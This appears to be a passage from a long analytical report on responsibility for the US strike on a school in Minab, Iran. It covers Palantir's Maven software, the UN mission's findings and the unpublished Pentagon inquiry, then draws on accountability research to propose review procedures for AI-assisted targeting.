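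Palantir has a large stake in this question. Its Pentagon contract for Maven is worth $1.3 billion, and in March the Pentagon made Maven an official programme across the armed services. The contract could confirm Palantir's claim that checking the data was the government's job, but it has not been made public. Palantir's claim that the software was not "at fault" depends on what counts as a fault. Software that combined a wrong record with 150 other data inputs would have worked as specified and still have helped to present the school as a target.

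Palantir's defence does not contradict the officials, who described a problem in how people used Maven and did not report a malfunction. But Palantir employees, including former senior military officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. Bloomberg does not report whether any of them knew what the staff were assuming. If any of them did, the company could have corrected the misunderstanding, whatever the contract required.

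After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible within months, but adding it does not show that Palantir had failed in an earlier duty. US courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of an earlier defect, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

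### How each part can be defended when the whole fails

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued for judging individuals by whether their own act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected both putting all the blame on the person at the top and spreading it across the whole organisation.

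This approach shows how much each party can truthfully say in its own defence over Minab. Only Palantir and Anthropic have defended themselves publicly. The other defences are ones that the reported facts would allow.

| Party | Available defence | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Noticed the changes and logged them | Did the analyst know that the note would not reach the targeting database? |
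| Managers of the database | Received no correction | Why did nobody recheck the entry after years of visible building work? |
| Targeting staff | Used the official record and approved software | Why did some expect Maven to catch old data? |
| Palantir | Had no contractual duty to check the data | Did it know what users expected? |
| Anthropic | Does not know whether anyone used Claude | Did it try to find out? |
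| The approver | Received a target that had passed the earlier steps | Did the approver know that the civilian harm team had not seen it? |
| Pentagon leaders | Did not have to require a civilian harm review | Why did they cut the team and compress the timetable? |

Each defence relies on a safeguard that was someone else's responsibility. The staff relied on the database and on Maven, Palantir relied on the government to keep the data current, and the approver relied on everyone earlier in the process. People can also remove a safeguard because they are relying on the others. Suppose that four independent checks would each catch half of all outdated records. Together they would miss one in 16. If two officials each remove one check, the remaining two will miss one in four. Each official can say that their check would have missed the error half the time anyway, but together they have made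 such errors four times as likely to get through.

Thompson's test is more useful here than asking which failure caused the strike, because ignorance excuses some of these people more than others. An approver who did not know that the record was old might have had no way to find out. Leaders who demanded 1,000 targets in a day and cut the staff who looked for civilians could have foreseen that some mistakes would get through, even if they knew nothing about the school in Minab. This judgement of how they ran the system could be wrong if they had evidence that the remaining checks were sufficient. The unpublished inquiry may show whether they did.

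### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd on the day of the Minab attack. US Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. It is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

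The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out an errant shot or stray damage from the attack on the base because the missiles hit the school more than once. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The school had operated since 2016, and anyone could have seen its murals, signs and playgrounds. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports the mission's finding that the failure to update the database and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence".

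Finally, the mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Truthout reports that the mission based this finding partly on statements by Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that dismissed rules on protecting civilians.

The first two findings fit what Bloomberg's sources said about the outdated record. Anzalone's report that the United States intentionally targeted the school building is accurate, but in the quoted findings the mission does not say that anyone knew it was a school. A force that believed the building was a naval headquarters would also target it intentionally, and might well strike it twice.

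The finding of recklessness is harder to support from public evidence. Recklessness depends on what particular people knew, but the mission attributed it to "the US". The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew the site had changed, but no public evidence shows that the note reached anyone who planned the strike. Leaders' public contempt for legal restraints could show that they tolerated a higher risk to civilians in general, but not what the person who approved the strike thought about this building. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, judged that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission had little chance to obtain the missing evidence because the US government did not answer its June requests for information and meetings.

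The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. The Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing. As reported, none of the three disputed a specific fact about the school or the database. The charge of bias towards Tehran is also weak, because the same report found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

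Some US politicians had already called the strike a mistake. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, apologised for it and said the United States would never do such a thing on purpose. Lawfare points out that calling the attack a mistake does not remove responsibility if US forces failed to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping their no-strike lists up to date.

### An inquiry without a published result

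In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command and ordered the investigation, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure in Congress that month to publish the findings.

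By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

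An election gives officials a reason to delay bad news, but they might also be removing secrets from the report or arguing over its conclusions, so the delay does not show what the report contains. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Under the House wording, however, the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the report is unfinished.

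Nobody has publicly reported any disciplinary action over the strike, though a reprimand could have stayed private. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. Nine months after the strike, no commander had been publicly named. By contrast, the head of Central Command admitted within three weeks that the 2021 Kabul strike was a mistake, although nobody was punished for it.

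Outside bodies have also tried to impose consequences. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, with an article that linked the school's destruction to the dismantling of civilian protection. In November Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Some of those cases were still being registered, and state immunity may stop them before any court examines the evidence.

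### Interests, evidence and motives

Several facts about the Minab strike do not depend on anonymous officials or on the government, which has remained silent. Commercial satellite images from years before the war show a separate, recognisable school. Missile fragments point to a US Tomahawk, and the UN mission also concluded that the US was responsible. The strike killed more than 150 people.

Most of what has been reported about events inside the US military comes from anonymous sources. They described the 2019 note, the uncorrected record in Maven, the minutes spent preparing lists, the missing civilian harm review and the staff's expectations of the software. Their account is detailed, fits the physical evidence and has not been specifically denied. But several news stories repeat the same Bloomberg interviews, so the number of articles does not show how many people have confirmed it.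 Claude's role, if it had one, remains unknown.

Every explanation serves the interests of whoever gave it, but this alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Palantir would have denied responsibility whether its software had worked perfectly or failed, so the denial is little evidence of either. A self-serving statement can also be true, as Palantir's description of its contract may well be. And if the speaker privately disbelieves the statement, it is not motivated reasoning.

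Trump's claim that Iran was responsible has three possible explanations. If nobody had yet told him what Pentagon personnel knew, he may have guessed wrong. If he had heard the preliminary finding and sincerely dismissed it because he did not want it to be true, his reasoning was motivated. If he had heard it and believed it, he misled the public. The dates of his briefings would narrow down the explanations, but when Bloomberg asked when the White House had learned of the mistake, a senior official cited the continuing investigation.

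The staff who prepared the target were under pressure to deliver a long list quickly, which gave them a reason to want each file to be in order. But nothing published shows that anyone saw evidence of a school and explained it away. Records from the last days of February could show whether they accepted old images that confirmed a military site but demanded new ones before taking a site off the list.

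## Which forms of accountability reduce biased reasoning

After a strike like the one on Minab, legislators and relatives of the dead usually call for more accountability. Whether that improves the next decision depends on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves, and to whom. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments and most commonly found that accountability made people take longer to decide. They can use that time to look for their own mistakes or to build a better defence of what they already think.

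### What the audience knows and wants

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when having to justify a judgement reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself.

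These conditions rule out the easier ways of coping with accountability. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can agree with it, and someone who has already taken a position can defend it. An uninformed audience may accept any argument that sounds good. Without those options, the best preparation is to look for objections before anyone else raises them, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

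Extra effort does not correct every bias. An approver who has never learned to combine a system's score with how common weapons stores are will not work out how to do so just because they expect an inspection. People who expect to justify their decisions can also give too much weight to irrelevant details, because each detail is something else they can cite.

An approver in a targeting cell usually answers to a commander who has set the priorities and may have asked for a certain number of targets. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, more accountability to that commander could mainly lead the approver to agree with the commander more. Similarly, Brown (1999) found in *Do the Right Thing* that accountability did not always lead advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered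 to. Such agreement may not last. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described people who move towards their audience's view and return to their earlier one when the audience has gone.

### Before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views in a recorded discussion with someone liberal, conservative or of unknown views. The experiment also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts before or after marking their position on a scale. Coders then rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side of the issue and 3 meant recognising at least two.

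| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they had not yet taken a position, and less complex if they had. Everyone who expected a discussion knew about it before taking a position, so early warning alone did not prevent this defensive drop in complexity. Taking a position hardly changed the anonymous group's scores, so the drop required both a position and an audience.

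Participants also shifted their positions towards those of their audience when they knew its views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal partner 5.49, and those expecting a conservative partner 4.37.

These policy questions had no correct answers, so the study could not show whether more complex thinking was also more accurate. Even the highest-scoring group averaged well below the score for recognising two sides of an issue. An earlier experiment by Tetlock (1983) is closer to an analyst's work. People read the evidence in a murder case in different orders and tended to give too much weight to what they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this bias, but those who learned it only after reading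 did not.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later tested accountability with machine advice. In their 2000 experiment, students using a simple flight simulator showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But imposing accountability made no clear difference in a 1998 study of 25 professional pilots that the three had also worked on. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the experiment hadn't created that feeling, so they may simply have been more careful people.

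### Process against outcome

Process accountability requires people to justify how they made a decision, while outcome accountability makes them answer for how it turned out. Judging the process seems fairer in war, where outcomes depend on luck as well as on the approver's care. Later experiments only partly support the idea that judging the process also produces better judgements.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, so that people could add them up, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Much of targeting involves this harder kind of task. For example, lorries arriving at night are more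 suspicious at a disused factory than at a bakery.

In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. This changed neither their accuracy nor their method, even in the simpler kind of task. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on process and outcome accountability, treats it as an open question whether the reported differences between the two are robust.

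In the largest test, which lasted ten months, outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts. In 2014 and 2015, the organisers of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency asked forecasters up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned the experiment's 1,850 participants to be judged on their accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or equally on both. They then scored each group's average forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group judged on reasoning 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between 0.28 and 0.33 is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a 63% chance and giving it 59%.

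The accuracy group's lead grew over time, but forecasters judged on their reasoning wrote explanations more useful to other people. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the organisers had recruited it separately and given it no training, so this comparison is weaker.

About three times a month, these forecasters learned the correct answer to a question. Approvers may never learn whether a target's description in the file was correct, and US investigators rarely visited the sites of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. If the official record wrongly shows no civilian deaths, outcome accountability will reward the approver's mistake.

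*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, describes how people can corrupt both outcome and process accountability. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they manipulated the timing of shipments to make earnings grow steadily. Intelligence analysts judged on accuracy could add easy predictions to their list, and a targeting cell could likewise add obvious targets. Process rules can turn into rituals that impress outsiders without changing how anyone thinks. Tetlock and Mellers recommend testing mixtures of the two kinds of accountability. For targeting, that would mean checking how approvers reasoned in every sampled case, and checking what was at the site whenever that can be determined.

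### The follow-up on selective adherence

It is not known whether accountability weakens selective adherence to algorithmic advice. The conference abstract *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's plan to repeat their Dutch experiment, with some participants randomly made accountable before they decided. It gives no results, and a search found no published version. In 2024 the two researchers still listed this kind of accountability among the remedies that needed testing.

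Accountability can reduce biased choices without improving participants' reasoning. Participants who guess that their audience opposes discrimination can make the choice it would like without weighing the algorithm's advice any better. Dutch civil servants may have done this after the childcare benefits scandal. An experiment could distinguish better reasoning from attempts to please the audience by also including cases in which the algorithm's harsh score for a minority candidate is correct.

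### A procedure for one target

These findings suggest a procedure for AI-assisted targeting. Nobody has tested the whole procedure in a targeting cell, and some steps have much better evidence than others. Suppose an analyst is preparing a file on a walled yard that may hold rockets.

1. **Record an initial judgement.** Before seeing the software's label, the analyst lists the evidence on both sides and puts the chance that the yard holds rockets at 60%. The analyst also writes that a recent image of people collecting food would lower this to below 30%.
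2. **Fix the threshold and the number of queries.** The commander has set a minimum score for all such files and allows three runs on images from the past week, with the majority answer counting. Staff cannot change these settings for one file. Two of the three runs give "rocket store".
3. **Show contrary evidence.** A second analyst, or software with instructions to look for objections, searches for reasons not to strike. The approver reads the results before seeing the label. The search finds a four-day-old photograph of people queueing for food at the gate.
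4. **Log the decision and any override.** The approver gives a reason for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The log also keeps every change to a label, score or estimate.
5. **Have outsiders review a random sample.** Reviewers from outside the command see what the approver saw, but not how any strike turned out. The sample includes rejected targets.

Without the initial record, the analyst could call the queue a cover for military activity and keep the estimate at 60%. The analyst can still argue this with the record in place, but has to explain why evidence that mattered an hour ago no longer does. Sometimes there will be a good reason, for example if the photograph turns out to show the yard next door.

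Recording an initial estimate could also make the analyst defensive, since Tetlock and colleagues found that people became defensive after taking a position. Listing the evidence on both sides first should reduce this risk, as should treating the estimate as one that everyone expects to change. But if the analyst records nothing, a reviewer cannot tell whether the contrary evidence had any effect.

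The times in this table are rough assumptions.

| Step | What it mainly addresses | Extra time | How to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement | Automation bias, and standards that shift to suit the wanted answer | 3 minutes | Look at the label first, or write "new intelligence" in every file |
| Fixed settings | Repeating queries until the wanted answer appears | 1 minute | Try out queries on another account, then log the three that worked |
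| Contrary evidence | Selective adherence, and honest errors from overlooked records | 5 minutes | List vague objections that fit any target |
| Log | Rules that make accepting easier than rejecting | 2 minutes | Choose "military necessity" from a menu every time |
| Outside review | Motivated reasoning, and excessive caution | 2 hours for one file in 50 | Let the unit choose the files or the reviewers |

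For 1,000 targets a day, the first four steps would take 11,000 minutes, or about 183 hours, and reviewing 20 files would take another 40. An armed force would need about 19 more people on 12-hour shifts, almost as many as the 20 approvers in the earlier example. After 30 days the reviewers would have checked 600 files, enough to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about two and a half percentage points if they could establish the truth about each site.

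The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. If every reviewer came from a civilian protection office, approvers would learn what those reviewers wanted to read. It would be better to draw reviewers from different commands, legal offices and inspectorates and assign them at random, so that approvers could not tell whether the next reviewer would worry more about killing civilians or letting a rocket crew escape.

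No step helps much with evidence the armed force does not have. In the Minab case, a search for contrary evidence would have found the analyst's 2019 remarks only if it had covered the separate system that held them. A search of open sources might have found the school's website.

### What outsiders find when they get access

Research on civilian algorithms gives some idea of what outside reviewers could find. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They could not see the code or training data, but they ran their own photographs through the software and counted the mistakes. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single average for everyone would have hidden.

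A count of mistakes often does not show what caused them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Using the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

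A targeting system that uses contact with fighters as a proxy for being a fighter could have a similar fault. An approver who sees one file at a time would be unlikely to notice it, since each file might look reasonable. A reviewer with many files and the definitions used in training could compare fighters with the doctors, shopkeepers and relatives who speak to them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors generally need access to a system's workings, data and documentation as well as its outputs.

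Audit laws can also fail if the audited organisation decides whether they apply. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted one. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. If an armed force decided for itself which strikes were "AI-assisted", outside reviewers could similarly be unable to tell whether a missing audit broke the rules.

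Outside auditors can examine military software. The Government Accountability Office reviewed ten Pentagon AI projects and found gaps in how officials applied the department's principles. But that review covered how the Pentagon managed the projects, and checking individual target files would require much more sensitive access.

### How existing rules compare

International rules on military AI are mostly political commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

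| Rule | Status | What it requires on accountability | Enforcement from outside the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Non-binding, with 58 endorsing states by late 2024 | A responsible human chain of command, auditable documentation and training against automation bias | None |
| REAIM summits | Non-binding, with 35 of 85 countries endorsing the 2026 text | Humans remain responsible, and states share information about oversight where security allows | None |
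| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty | Under principles agreed in 2019, accountability cannot pass to machines | None |
| US law on autonomous weapons | In force | Annual reports to Congress on their approval and deployment, through 2029 | Congress |
| US defence bills of 2026 | Proposed | Appropriate human judgement when AI helps plan attacks, and release of the Minab report to Congress | Congress, if enacted |

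The Political Declaration comes closest to process accountability, because states that endorse it agree to document how they build military AI. But only the state's own defence personnel can audit that documentation. An approver or developer may know these auditors and what their superiors want. China, Russia and Iran have not endorsed the declaration.

China supported the first REAIM summit's call to action but not the Seoul document, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 text. Even if a state endorsed it, no inspector can visit that state's targeting cells and no court can hear a complaint that it broke its commitment.

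The UN's main talks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out most decision-support software. The group holding the talks works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and its current mandate ends in 2026. The General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in resolutions in 2024 and 2025, which led to consultations among states but created no inspection powers.

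US law offers the only outside enforcement in the table. Congress can demand documents, question officials and withhold money. But the existing reporting duty covers autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could comply without mentioning how its staff use Maven. The Senate bill would fill that gap. To enforce the bill's requirement for human judgement, however, Congress would need records that show what the approver examined and how long the review took.

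Civilian regulators are unlikely to provide the missing oversight. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities investigate high-risk systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Speed

A rocket crew may leave before staff have finished the log. When a target could move that soon, the armed force could use a shorter procedure, with fixed settings and one quick search for contrary evidence, and staff could finish writing their reasons afterwards. Reviewers would check a larger share of these files, because staff who write their reasons after a strike are more likely to defend it.

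That exception would not cover most buildings, because they don't move. Commanders may still need to hit many fixed sites at once at the start of a war, before the enemy disperses, but staff can complete most of the procedure months earlier and then recheck only what may have changed. The school at Minab, for example, had been separate from the naval compound for about a decade.

Units under pressure could start calling every target urgent. If the share of targets marked urgent rose from 10% to 60% in a week, a reviewer could see the rise in the log and ask whether the enemy had changed its behaviour or the unit had found a way around the rules.

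### Secrecy

Target files can reveal informants, intercepted calls and what a satellite can see. A published threshold could also help fighters stay below it. These are good reasons to keep the files from the public, but people with security clearances could still review them. The Air Force inspector general, who was outside the command that carried out the Kabul strike, questioned witnesses about it under oath.

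Reviewers could publish totals after a delay, such as the number of files they checked, the share with serious errors and the share in which staff had broken the procedure. Intelligence from an ally is harder to handle if the ally has forbidden its release to anyone outside the operation. Reviewers might have to leave out files that contain it, and should then report how many they could not see.

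Even with cleared reviewers, secrecy remains a problem because the public would have to trust the reviewers without being able to question them or read the files they use. A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing some of the reviewers, so that the armed force does not select everyone who judges it.

### Defensive caution

The strongest military objection is that approvers who fear an inquiry will reject lawful targets to protect themselves. They may never face questions for letting a rocket crew escape, but they may lose their careers for killing a family. Gersen and Stephenson explain in *Over-Accountability* how even a rational but poorly informed public can reward officials for bad actions and punish them for good ones, which gives officials a reason to choose the action that looks right even when another would be better.

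Tetlock and Mellers argue that unless accountability improves how intelligence analysts process information, or what information they have, it can only change the mix of their errors. In a hypothetical example, approvers consider 900 military sites and 100 civilian ones. After new rules take effect, they approve 15 civilian sites instead of 40.

| | Military sites approved | Civilian sites approved | Share of rejected sites that were military |
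|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 810 | 40 | 60% |
| Approvers become more cautious | 630 | 15 | 76% |
| Approvers judge better | 810 | 15 | 51% |

An inquiry that looks only at mistaken strikes would find the same improvement in both cases. In the cautious case, the approvers demand more evidence but are no better at telling the two kinds of site apart, so they also spare 180 more military sites. A society may want that trade, but commanders should know they are making it. The outside reviewers therefore need to see rejected targets too. If approvers know that someone will also examine their refusals, rejecting every doubtful target is no longer the safe choice.

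To encourage candid log entries, reviewers could leave ordinary mistakes out of disciplinary files but report suspected crimes and deliberate falsification. An analyst could then write "I was unsure about the photograph" without risking a career, and consequences would remain possible, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Commanders would also have to accept some wasted effort. In experiments on financial auditing, evaluators marked down staff who had made justified extra checks but found nothing wrong. The cost of the checks may be one reason, but explaining in the budget file why the work had gone over budget did not reduce the penalty. An analyst who delays a strike to get a new photograph, which then confirms that the rockets are there, could expect a similar reaction. Reviewers who do not know how the case ended can judge whether the delay was reasonable given the evidence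 at the time, and their judgment could be included in the analyst's next performance report.
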